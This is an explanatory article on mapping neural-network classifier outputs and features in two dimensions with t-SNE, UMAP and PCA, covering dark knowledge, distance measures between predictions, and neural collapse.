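# Mapping classifier outputs in two dimensions to find the inputs a model treats alike

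## What a map of classifier outputs shows

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which return a list of numbers, one for each class, rather than only a label. A map of classifier outputs shows thousands of inputs as points in two dimensions, placed by an algorithm so that inputs with similar lists usually land close together. Researchers and engineers use these maps to look over a model's behaviour on a whole dataset at once, because an accuracy figure gives too little detail and reading the predictions one by one takes too long.

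### From scores to probabilities

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, its activations, and the network computes every activation from the layer before: it multiplies the earlier activations by learned weights, adds a constant (the bias), and usually applies some simple function to the result. The last set of weighted sums has one number per class. These raw class scores are the logits. They can be of any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write the probability of class $i$, whose logit is $z_i$, as

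$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is a "temperature", normally 1. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits 6 for cat, 2.5 for dog and −1 for airplane. The exponentials are about 403, 12.2 and 0.37, so the probabilities are 0.970, 0.029 and 0.001. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, so at $T = 4$ the same logits give 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The full list of class probabilities for one input is its prediction vector.

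The penultimate features are the activations of the layer just before the logits. They often far outnumber the classes. One network in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2016) had 512 penultimate features and ten logits. People make maps from all three kinds of vector.

### What the lower-ranked probabilities add

Two predictions made with the same confidence can deserve different levels of trust. *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two images that a classifier labels "cat" with probability 0.95. The second most likely class is dog for one image and airplane for the other, both at 0.03. Confusing a cat with a dog makes sense and confusing it with an airplane does not, so the second prediction deserves less trust. Telling the two predictions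 apart requires the full vector of class probabilities, because the top class and its probability are the same for both. If the remaining probabilities also match, so does the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, because it ignores which class each probability belongs to.

This information in the lower-ranked probabilities is called dark knowledge. The term comes from *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean that shows several handwritten 2s with the outputs a network gave them. One 2 resembles a 1 and little else, while another looks a little like a 4 and a 7. These probabilities can be tiny. In the 2015 paper, Hinton and colleagues describe a 2 that gets a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another 2 with the figures reversed.

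The best evidence that a probability as small as one in a million carries information comes from distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one that made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's probabilities, softened at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. The researchers then repeated the transfer without any images of 3s. The small network still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised its bias for that class, though they tuned the increase on the test set, which somewhat inflates the figure. It must have learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

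In the same paper, Hinton and colleagues use a method closely related to these maps. They took a Google network trained on 100 million images with 15,000 labels and grouped the classes it tended to predict together, without using the true labels. One group contained bridge, cable-stayed bridge, suspension bridge, viaduct and chimney. Their method groups classes, whereas a map of outputs arranges individual inputs. They also warn that very negative logits could be very noisy because training hardly constrains them, so the scores for the least likely classes may be uninformative.

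### Reading a map

Nobody can see a pattern by reading ten numbers for each of several thousand images, let alone 512. Dimensionality reduction replaces each long vector with a short one, here a pair of coordinates, and aims to preserve as much of the original vectors' structure as possible. Methods differ in which structure they are designed to preserve. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE, a neighbour embedding designed mainly to keep each point's nearest neighbours near it.

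One of the maps that Rauber and colleagues made with t-SNE shows 2,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as truck, automobile and bird. Each point is one photograph, placed according to its features from the second-to-last layer of a network that classified about 79% of the pictures correctly. The point's colour shows the photograph's class, which t-SNE did not use to place it. Triangles mark the photographs that the network got wrong, and dots mark the rest. The axes have no meaning, so the map is read by looking at which points lie close together.

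Trucks form a large cluster on the map, which suggests that the network computed similar features for them. One automobile sits in the middle of that cluster, and its picture looks very much like a truck. The colours mix towards the centre of the map, where most of the triangles also appear. The paper calls such an area a confusion zone.

Some maps also have bridges, which are strands of points that join two clusters. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives the usual interpretation, that an image with high probabilities for several classes might lie close to a decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another. Xu and colleagues checked this interpretation on a bridge between airplanes and birds in a map made with DarkSight, their method for mapping prediction vectors. The probability did pass smoothly from airplane to bird along the bridge. But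 the transition was hardly visible on t-SNE maps of the same classifier, because t-SNE had packed the 38 doubtful images into a small area. Bridges are therefore worth investigating, but a clean gap between clusters does not prove that the model had no doubtful cases.

### What people ask of a map

Most people who make such a map want to know which classes the model confuses. Pairs of classes whose colours overlap or join on the map are worth checking.

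A class that splits into two or more clusters on a map may contain several kinds of input. Van der Maaten and Hinton found "continental" sevens in a small separate cluster on a map of handwritten digits. On their map of face photographs, some people's ten pictures split into two clusters, usually because head direction, expression or glasses differed between pictures. Both maps were made from pixels, not classifier outputs, but a split class on a map of classifier outputs could have a similar explanation.

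The map can also help find wrong labels. A point of one colour deep inside a cluster of another colour may be misclassified or mislabelled, and someone has to open the image to find out which. The map can also show inputs whose whole prediction vector is unlike the others. Xu and colleagues call these predictive outliers and suggest that the classifier's predictions may be less reliable for them. The cat image with a small predicted probability of airplane may be an example.

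### Similar outputs and similar processing

A model can give two inputs similar outputs even when it processes them differently. The logits depend only on the penultimate features, so two inputs with identical features must get identical logits, but the converse is false. With 512 features and ten logits, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit, so very different internal states can produce the same prediction vector.

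Real classifiers can give the same answer for different reasons. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) presents a method called SpRAy, which groups inputs by their heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. SpRAy found four strategies behind the answer "horse" for the horse photographs in a standard image collection. The classifier relied on a horse with its rider in some photographs, and on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings in others. The other two strategies relied on a source tag printed on the picture, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

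A map of classifier outputs can support the claim that a model gives similar answers for two inputs, but it can't show whether the model does so for the same reasons. For example, a photograph with a rider and a photograph with a tag could get the same prediction vector and so appear side by side. A map of penultimate-layer features can separate inputs that have the same output, but earlier layers may still have processed neighboring inputs on that map differently.

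### The first maps of networks

Van der Maaten and Hinton made the earliest t-SNE maps without a trained classifier. They compressed 6,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits from 784 pixel values each to 30 numbers, and the map they made from those numbers separated the ten digits almost perfectly.

Five years later, in *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) applied t-SNE to the activations of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Activations from near the input showed no clear grouping by meaning, but those from the second-to-last hidden layer separated indoor scenes from outdoor ones, although the network had not been trained to distinguish them. The grouping also appeared on a separate collection of scene photographs.

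In 2014 Andrej Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* put the photographs themselves on the map. It used 50,000 ImageNet images, each represented by 4,096 features from the network's penultimate layer. A flat map can't exactly preserve the distances between such vectors, so Karpathy made one version with "seams" between neighbouring photographs. A seam is black where the two photographs' original vectors were close and bright red where they were far apart.

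Until 2016 most researchers used these pictures as illustrations, but Rauber and colleagues set out to learn something from them. They trained two types of network, a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of layers) and a convolutional network (a design suited to images), on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They scored each map by its "neighbourhood hit", the share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to its own class, averaged over all points. Ten equally large classes scattered at random would score about 10%.

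| Test images | Vectors on the map | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.1% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, before training | 83.8% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, after training | 98.4% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, before training | 20.9% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, first hidden layer, after training | 52.8% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, after training | 67.0% |
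| SVHN | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 53.4% |

The figures rise with training and with depth. Surprisingly, the untrained MNIST network's map also separated the digits fairly well, even though its weights were random, because the digits are already fairly well separated in the pixels. So clusters on a map do not show that the model learned anything. A map of the same network before training, or of the raw inputs, is an easy comparison.

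The most useful finding came from SVHN, where each digit class formed two clusters on the map. When Rauber and colleagues looked at the images, they found dark digits on a light background in one cluster and light digits on a dark background in the other. They reduced every image to its edges to remove this difference, then retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the perceptron (1,030 more test images correct) and by 0.65 points for the convolutional network, and the double clusters disappeared from the maps. Others had already found that adjusting the contrast of these images sometimes helps, but the map gave a reason for the improvement. The convolutional network misclassified only two images in a sample of the training set, and one of them had the wrong label.

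Rauber and colleagues were cautious about single points because a different random start for t-SNE can make an outlier appear or vanish. They therefore advise measuring a map's quality before relying on it. They thought the large patterns, such as the light and dark digits, were extremely unlikely to be artefacts. That seems right for a pattern they confirmed by looking at the images and retraining the networks. But t-SNE can also produce clusters that are not in the original vectors, and few users run similar checks.

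### The order of the work

The practitioner first runs the inputs through the model and saves each one's vector, predicted class and label, along with a way to find the original input. They then map the vectors in two dimensions. Before naming any cluster, they check whether the same group exists in the original vectors, since it is easy to think up an explanation for a group that exists only on the map. To interpret a group, they find out what its inputs have in common and check the answer against inputs outside it. Finally, they classify new inputs using the labelled examples around them.

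## Choosing the vectors and the distance between them

A map can show only differences that exist in the original vectors, and methods such as t-SNE begin by measuring the distances between those vectors. Before drawing the map, the practitioner has to choose which numbers to save as the vector for each input and how to measure the distance between two vectors. Either choice can change which inputs count as alike.

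### Three predictions and two distances

The probabilities in a prediction vector add up to 1, so with $K$ classes the first $K-1$ of them determine the last. A two-class model's predictions therefore lie on a line, and a three-class model's lie in a triangle, which a two-dimensional plot can show exactly without dimensionality reduction. Each corner of the triangle stands for certainty about one class, and each prediction is the average of the corners, weighted by its probabilities. With four or more classes, a two-dimensional plot has to lose some information.

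Take a model that chooses between cat, dog and airplane, and three photographs that it labels "cat":

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| b | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

On the triangle, a and b almost coincide near the cat corner, while c lies more than a third of the way to the dog corner. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. It is 0.04 between a and b and 0.49 between a and c, so by this measure a and b are alike and c differs from both.

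Taking the natural logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of the three logarithms gives (2.57, −0.59, −1.98) for a, (2.57, −1.98, −0.59) for b and (1.51, 1.08, −2.59) for c. The Euclidean distance between these centred log-probabilities is 1.96 for a and b and 2.07 for a and c, so b is almost as far from a as c is. Logarithms turn ratios into differences. The dog probability for a is four times that for b, and a fourfold ratio gives the same difference in logarithms whether the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01 or 0.8 and 0.2.

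Either distance can be right, depending on the purpose. Someone looking for photographs near the boundary between cat and dog wants a and b close together and c far from both. But someone interested in dark knowledge wants a and b far apart, because the model's second choice is dog for one and airplane for the other.

The choice matters more for real classifiers than the triangle suggests, because most of their predictions are close to certain. In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) plotted a ten-class network's output probabilities for photographs of planes, cars, ships and trucks. Most points lay along the edges of a tetrahedron, because the network rarely gave more than two classes a noticeable probability. Under Euclidean distance on probabilities, all the predictions near one corner are almost identical.

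### Distances made for probabilities

Several measures fall between these two extremes. The Hellinger distance takes the square root of every probability before measuring the straight-line distance:

$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1. It compares the square roots of probabilities, so a change from 0.01 to 0.04 counts as much as a change from 0.81 to 1. Logarithms would give small probabilities far more weight.

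The other two measures build on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two predictions, weighted by the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. The symmetric KL divergence averages the two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Each class contributes the difference between its two probabilities multiplied by the log of their ratio, so a large ratio between two tiny probabilities adds little. But the contribution grows without limit if one probability approaches zero and the other does not.

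The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing both predictions with their average, $M=(P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P,M)+\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q,M)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The symmetric KL divergence does not obey this inequality, which can cause errors in software that uses it to speed up the search for neighbours.

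| Measure | a to b | a to c | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, probabilities | 0.04 | 0.49 | 11.7 |
| Symmetric KL divergence | 0.04 | 0.48 | 11.5 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.10 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Euclidean, centred log-probabilities | 1.96 | 2.07 | 1.1 |

The symmetric KL divergence looks extreme here only because it grows like a squared distance. The square roots of its two values are 0.20 and 0.69, a ratio of 3.4. Raising the softmax temperature to 2 has a similar effect to using the Hellinger distance, because this takes the square roots of the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The Euclidean distances between the softened predictions are 0.11 and 0.36.

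The measures respond differently to changes in very small probabilities. Suppose one photograph has an airplane probability of 0.01 and another has 0.0001. If the second probability fell to 10⁻¹⁰, the airplane class's contribution to the symmetric KL divergence would roughly quadruple, while its contribution to the squared Hellinger distance would rise by 23%.

Centred log-probabilities are even more sensitive to small probabilities. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a model gives one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. If their other probabilities matched, the two images would be 9.8 apart in centred log-probabilities, but their Hellinger distance would be about 0.001. Because the smallest probabilities may be mostly noise, one check is to set a floor, such as one in a million, raise every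 probability below it to that value before taking logarithms, and see whether the same groups appear.

Xu and colleagues found that the symmetric KL divergence gave more informative pictures than the ordinary KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. But they used it to fit a map's predictions to a classifier's, so the result is weak evidence about which distance works best between two inputs.

### What logits keep

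The softmax function subtracts the same number from every logit to produce the log-probabilities:

$$\log q_i = z_i-\log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

For each input, the logits and log-probabilities differ by the same number in every class. Subtracting the average cancels that number, so centred logits and centred log-probabilities are the same vectors. Logits are better to save because they can be converted to probabilities later, whereas the common 16-bit half-precision format stores a probability of one in a billion as zero, which has no logarithm. But logits need centring before their distances are measured, because the logits (6, 2.5, −1) and (8, 4.5, 1) are about 3.5 apart even though they give identical probabilities.

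Logits can contain information about an image beyond its class, even though a perfect classifier could discard everything else. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to rebuild ImageNet photographs from their logits alone. On photographs that neither network had seen in training, the reconstructions generally kept the colours, textures and background. They lost the left–right orientation, the exact positions of objects and the number of objects, such as hockey players. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that orientation and position were lost because the classifiers had trained on altered copies of the images, a practice called data augmentation.

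The second network had also learned what photographs usually look like, so a realistic reconstruction is weak evidence unless it matches the particular original. How closely it matched depended on the classifier's training. Four people judged the reconstructions closer to the original in 76.5% of comparisons when the classifier had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a model. A cluster on a map of logits may therefore consist of images with a similar background or colour, and the same images may not form a cluster for another model.

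Longer lists of logits can hold more of this detail. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models, which take an image and a text, whether a given object was in a picture. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read properties of the scene from the models' internal activations and from their logits. The probes could read nearly every property almost perfectly from the internal activations. With only the logits for "Yes" and "No", they could read mainly properties that could alter the answer, such as noise added to the image. With more logits, they could also read the object's size or material when the question had not mentioned it, and to some extent the properties of other objects. These models have a logit for every word or word fragment in a large vocabulary, so the comparison with an ordinary classifier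 is loose, but a two-class model's logits are probably a poor place to look for unexpected kinds of input.

### What the penultimate features add

The feature directions that have no effect on the logits may still contain useful information. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) offers indirect evidence from networks that learn from images without labels and have an extra linear layer at the end during training. The paper isolated the part of the features that has no effect on this layer's output. On every dataset tested except ImageNet, that part was more useful for classifying images than the output itself. A classifier's logits also come from a linear layer, so its penultimate features could hold similar unused information.

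Features also raise a question about length. Hoyt and Owen found that the features of each class often formed a comet shape, stretching outwards from a core that all the classes shared. Two images of the same class could point in nearly the same direction from the core but lie at very different distances from it. The cosine distance ignores length:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The vectors (1, 2) and (3, 6) have a cosine distance of 0 because they point in the same direction, but a Euclidean distance of about 4.5 because their lengths differ. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect comet-shaped clusters. It proves that, for small networks and data that are easy to separate, the features of each class converge on one direction, although their lengths may still differ. Cosine distance is therefore a sensible choice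 for finding inputs of the same kind. Euclidean distance also takes length into account, which may help to find doubtful inputs, since the comets overlap near the core.

### Two kinds of bag

The features can also come from layers earlier than the one just before the logits. Hoyt and Owen made t-SNE maps at sixteen depths of a 177-layer network that classified Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They used test images and the same random seed for every map, to make comparison easier.

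Up to layer 49, pictures of bags formed two widely separated clusters on the map. One contained purses with a handle standing well above the bag. The other contained clutches, which have no strap, and satchels, whose straps lie close to the bag. The clusters had connected by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by layer 163 or 173. Training rewarded the network for recognising a bag but not for distinguishing one kind from another.

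The same layers separated other classes. Sandals split from the other footwear by layer 69, and sneakers from ankle boots by layer 101. Shirts, coats, pullovers and the other upper-body clothes separated from one another only towards layer 173. Mapping only the last layer gives the clearest view of the classes but may miss a division within one of them.

A merged cluster on the map can hide a distinction that remains in the features. Hoyt and Owen also found the direction along which the bag features varied most and plotted a histogram of the bags' positions along it. The histogram had two clear humps by layer 27. At layer 173 the humps nearly touched, but the images at the two extremes were still visibly different kinds of bag. For sandals, the histograms had two humps at intermediate layers where t-SNE had shown no clear division, with flat sandals at one extreme and high-heeled ones at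 the other. Looking along a single direction is a crude method, and it can miss a class with three or more kinds.

They repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10 with a different network. Cats and dogs were still connected in the last layer mapped before the output. On the map of the output probabilities, the two classes were well separated, although some cats that the network had misclassified with high confidence lay at one end of the dog cluster. The output map alone would make cats and dogs look easier to separate than they were.

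### Neural collapse

The merging of the bags resembles neural collapse, a wider pattern in which the penultimate features of a class contract towards a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks on seven image collections and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During that phase, the differences between features within each class shrank towards zero, and the class averages became equally far from one another.

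A simple measure of the contraction divides the spread within classes by the spread between them:

$$\frac{\text{average of } \|h-\mu_y\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mu_c-\mu\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the feature vector of one image, $\mu_y$ is the average for that image's class, $\mu_c$ runs over all the class averages, and $\mu$ is their overall average. The value is 0 when collapse is complete.

In a fully collapsed network, the class averages would be equally spaced, so cat would be exactly as far from dog as from airplane. With ten classes, the angle between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, would be about 96 degrees. Two clusters being neighbors on a map of the training images would therefore not be evidence that the network treats their classes as similar.

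Few networks used in practice collapse that completely. Papyan and colleagues trained on classes of equal size, without data augmentation, for hundreds of passes through the data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked networks through training of standard length on two image and two text datasets and found no strong evidence of collapse on any of them. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a clear collapse on MNIST, where the spread within a class was less than a thousandth of the length of the class average, but argues that large modern datasets leave considerable variation within classes, which differs in amount from class to class.

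Classes can also be easy to tell apart without any collapse. *The Sign Code* (2026) describes networks that classify house numbers in which the spread within classes was larger than the spread between them. But in the wider and deeper networks, most images had a pattern of positive and negative activations that no image of another class shared.

### Subclasses that survive

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents neural collapse as the suppression of all information other than the class. If that were literally true, looking for subtypes in the penultimate features of a collapsed network would be pointless. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They then trained a network on only the five merged labels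 until its features collapsed into five clusters.

They then made a separate t-SNE map of each merged class. Each map showed two well-separated clusters that matched the original classes. To measure how well the features still distinguished those classes, they split every merged class into two groups on its map, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the features to predict the groups. It identified the original ten classes of the test images with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. If the features had fully collapsed, accuracy would have been at most 50%, because the two classes in each pair would have had identical features.

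Yang and colleagues had to know that each merged class had two parts, and they matched the groups to the original classes in whichever way scored best, but neither advantage could raise an uninformative grouping to 93%. The original classes were also still visible after 1,000 passes through the data, even though the contraction had made the differences within a merged class very small compared with the differences between classes.

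How much of the subclass structure survives depends on how different the subclasses are. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 natural groups, and Yang and colleagues trained a network on only the group labels. On a map of one vehicle group, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the subclasses separated much better. This may explain why Hoyt and Owen's bags merged while airplanes and dogs did not, since two kinds of bag have far more in common than an airplane and a dog. The architecture also matters, as the subclasses were visible in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks.

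*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that variation within classes survived extensive training on a much larger scale. The model learns to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names, and differences between individuals of a species remained in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. The paper attributes this partly to the names, which give related species related targets, and partly to the number of species, which far exceeds the 768 dimensions of the model's vectors.

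Both results are reasons to map one class at a time when looking for subtypes. On a map of all classes, the large differences between classes can hide the smaller differences within each class.

### Matching the vectors to the question

Prediction vectors with the Hellinger distance are a reasonable start for finding out which classes a model confuses. They separate doubtful inputs from confident ones and give little weight to one-in-a-million probabilities. Centred logits are better for finding confident predictions with an unusual second choice. Penultimate features are useful for finding subtypes, or inputs that the model classifies the same way for different reasons. If they show nothing, an earlier layer is worth trying. Xu and colleagues compared t-SNE maps of all three kinds of output for the same classifiers.

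There is seldom a reason to save only one set of vectors, since 512 features at four bytes each take about 20 megabytes for 10,000 inputs. Earlier layers can have many thousands of activations per input, so Hoyt and Owen first reduced them to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 100 as the usual range for this step.

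### Which inputs to include

A map should normally show held-out inputs, which the model did not train on. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the spread within classes for several networks on five image collections. They trained every network until it made no errors on its training images. The features of the training images contracted far more than those of the test images, which did not collapse in any of the experiments. A map of the training images would have shown tight clusters and no errors, hiding the confusions that the map is meant to reveal.

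The main exception is a search for wrong labels in the training set. A network that has memorised a wrong label may place the image among the others with that label. To avoid this, one can divide the training set into five parts and record the vectors for each part with a network trained on the other four. The five sets of prediction vectors can go on one map, but the feature vectors can't, because each network learns its own features and the same position in two networks' vectors need not mean the same thing.

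Dropout, which randomly disables activations during training, and random cropping or flipping can give the same image a different vector each time, so they should be off when the vectors are recorded.

A rare class that looks compact in the training data may be much more scattered among new inputs. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a limit on how far the spread of a class in the training data can differ from its spread in the whole population. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so it is ten times looser for a class with 100 examples than for one with 10,000. Unequal class sizes in training can also change where the classes lie. *The Exploration of Neural Collapse under Imbalanced Data* (2024) reviews theoretical work in which the arrangement of the features depends on the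 class sizes and need not be equally spaced. Two rare classes may therefore lie close together partly because they have few training examples.

Duplicates can create a cluster. Suppose a dataset contains thirty copies of one photograph and the mapping method uses each point's fifteen nearest neighbours. Every neighbour of a copy will be another copy, so the thirty may form a separate cluster that reveals nothing about the model. Exact copies are easy to remove automatically. Near-copies, such as consecutive video frames, are harder to detect, but a first map can help. De Bodt and colleagues list duplicated samples among the problems that such maps have exposed. Copies shared between the training and held-out sets should also be removed, since the model has already learned from them.

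The proportions of the classes on the map affect what its clusters seem to contain. Suppose a collection has 5,000 dogs and 100 cats, and a model labels every cat correctly but also labels 2% of the dogs "cat". On a map of the whole collection, half of the 200 inputs labeled "cat" would be dogs. With 1,000 of each animal, the same model would label 1,000 cats and only 20 dogs "cat". The natural proportions are right for judging how often a prediction will be wrong in use. Equal numbers give a rare class enough points to reveal its subtypes, but the density of points then no longer reflects how common the inputs are.

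## How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

Once the practitioner has chosen the vectors and a distance, an algorithm turns them into positions on a map. t-SNE and UMAP move the points around until near neighbours lie together. Principal component analysis (PCA), which can shorten long feature vectors, can also make a map by itself. A PCA map is quick to make and its axes have a meaning, so it is a good first map.

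### PCA as a baseline

PCA subtracts the average vector $\bar{x}$ from each original vector $x_i$ and computes the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of $S$. They are perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, in order of decreasing variance $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$. The map uses the first two as its axes:

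$$y_i=\big(u_1\cdot(x_i-\bar{x}),\ u_2\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})\big)$$

No other linear method keeps more of the variance in two dimensions than PCA. The share it keeps is $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/\sum_m\lambda_m$, and de Bodt and colleagues recommend printing each component's share on its axis.

In a linear method, each coordinate is a weighted sum of the original numbers, so the weights show what each axis means. If an axis has positive weights for the logits of cat, dog and horse and negative weights for truck and ship, it runs from vehicles to animals. Linear methods also preserve averages. When the original numbers are probabilities, a prediction of 50% cat and 50% dog lands exactly halfway between predictions of 100% cat and 100% dog, which t-SNE and UMAP do not guarantee.

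Two inputs that are far apart on a PCA map are at least as far apart in the original vectors, but two that overlap on the map may differ along a later component. How often this happens depends on the data. The first two components kept 49% of the variance in de Bodt and colleagues' dataset of mouse brain cells, but only 5.8% in their dataset of human genotypes.

Classifiers with many classes are hard to map with PCA. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes of equal size, the class averages would vary equally in nine directions, so two components would keep only two ninths of the variance, about 22%. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) gives an example of ten round clouds of points whose centres are only half a cloud's radius apart. PCA merged the clouds into one mass, while t-SNE separated them.

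### From distances to affinities

t-SNE first converts distances into affinities, which are high for near neighbours and almost zero for everything else. It centres a bell curve, or Gaussian, on each point $x_i$. The affinity of point $j$ for point $i$ is the height of the curve at $x_j$, divided by the total height at all the other points:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i}g_{ik}},\qquad g_{ij}=e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

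Here $g_{ij}$ is the height of the curve. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ is its width, and each point has its own.

Suppose a point has only three neighbours, at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, and a bandwidth of 1. The heights are $e^{-0.5}=0.607$, $e^{-2}=0.135$ and $e^{-4.5}=0.011$, which add up to 0.753. Dividing by this total gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, so the nearest neighbour has most of the weight.

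The perplexity expresses this as an effective number of neighbours. It is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, in bits:

$$\mathrm{Perp}_i=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_{j\neq i}p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

The entropy in the example is 0.79 bits, so the perplexity is about 1.7. Three equal affinities would give a perplexity of exactly 3. Doubling the bandwidth makes the affinities more even:

| Squared distance | Affinity, bandwidth 1 | Affinity, bandwidth 2 |
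|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| **Perplexity** | **1.7** | **2.8** |

The practitioner sets one perplexity for the whole map, and t-SNE searches for the bandwidth that produces it at each point. The bandwidth is narrower where points are more crowded. Doubling every distance in the data would double every bandwidth and leave the affinities unchanged, so the overall scale of the distances does not affect the map.

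The affinity of $j$ for $i$ usually differs from that of $i$ for $j$, because the two bandwidths differ. t-SNE averages them and divides by the number of points $n$, so that all the affinities together add up to 1:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This also keeps outliers attached to the rest of the map. Other points may have almost no affinity for an outlier, but the outlier's own affinities add up to 1 before the averaging, so its affinities afterward total at least $1/2n$.

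### Moving the points

t-SNE gives each input a position $y_i$ on the map and computes affinities between these positions too. Here it replaces the Gaussian with a Student t-distribution, whose curve falls much more slowly at large distances:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}w_{kl}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}$$

In the example, the three neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 in the original vectors. If the nearest is at distance 1 on the map, the others would have to be at about 2.8 and 10.4 to match the ratios between the three affinities. If the map also used a Gaussian of bandwidth 1 instead of the t-distribution, they would be at 2 and 3. The t-distribution therefore pushes moderately distant points much further away, which makes room for the many neighbours a point can have in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

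The objective is the KL divergence between the two sets of affinities:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Separating true neighbours adds a lot to this sum, because their $p_{ij}$ is large and their $q_{ij}$ becomes small. Placing two unrelated points together adds much less. It increases the sum only indirectly, because all the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and a high value for one pair leaves less for the others.

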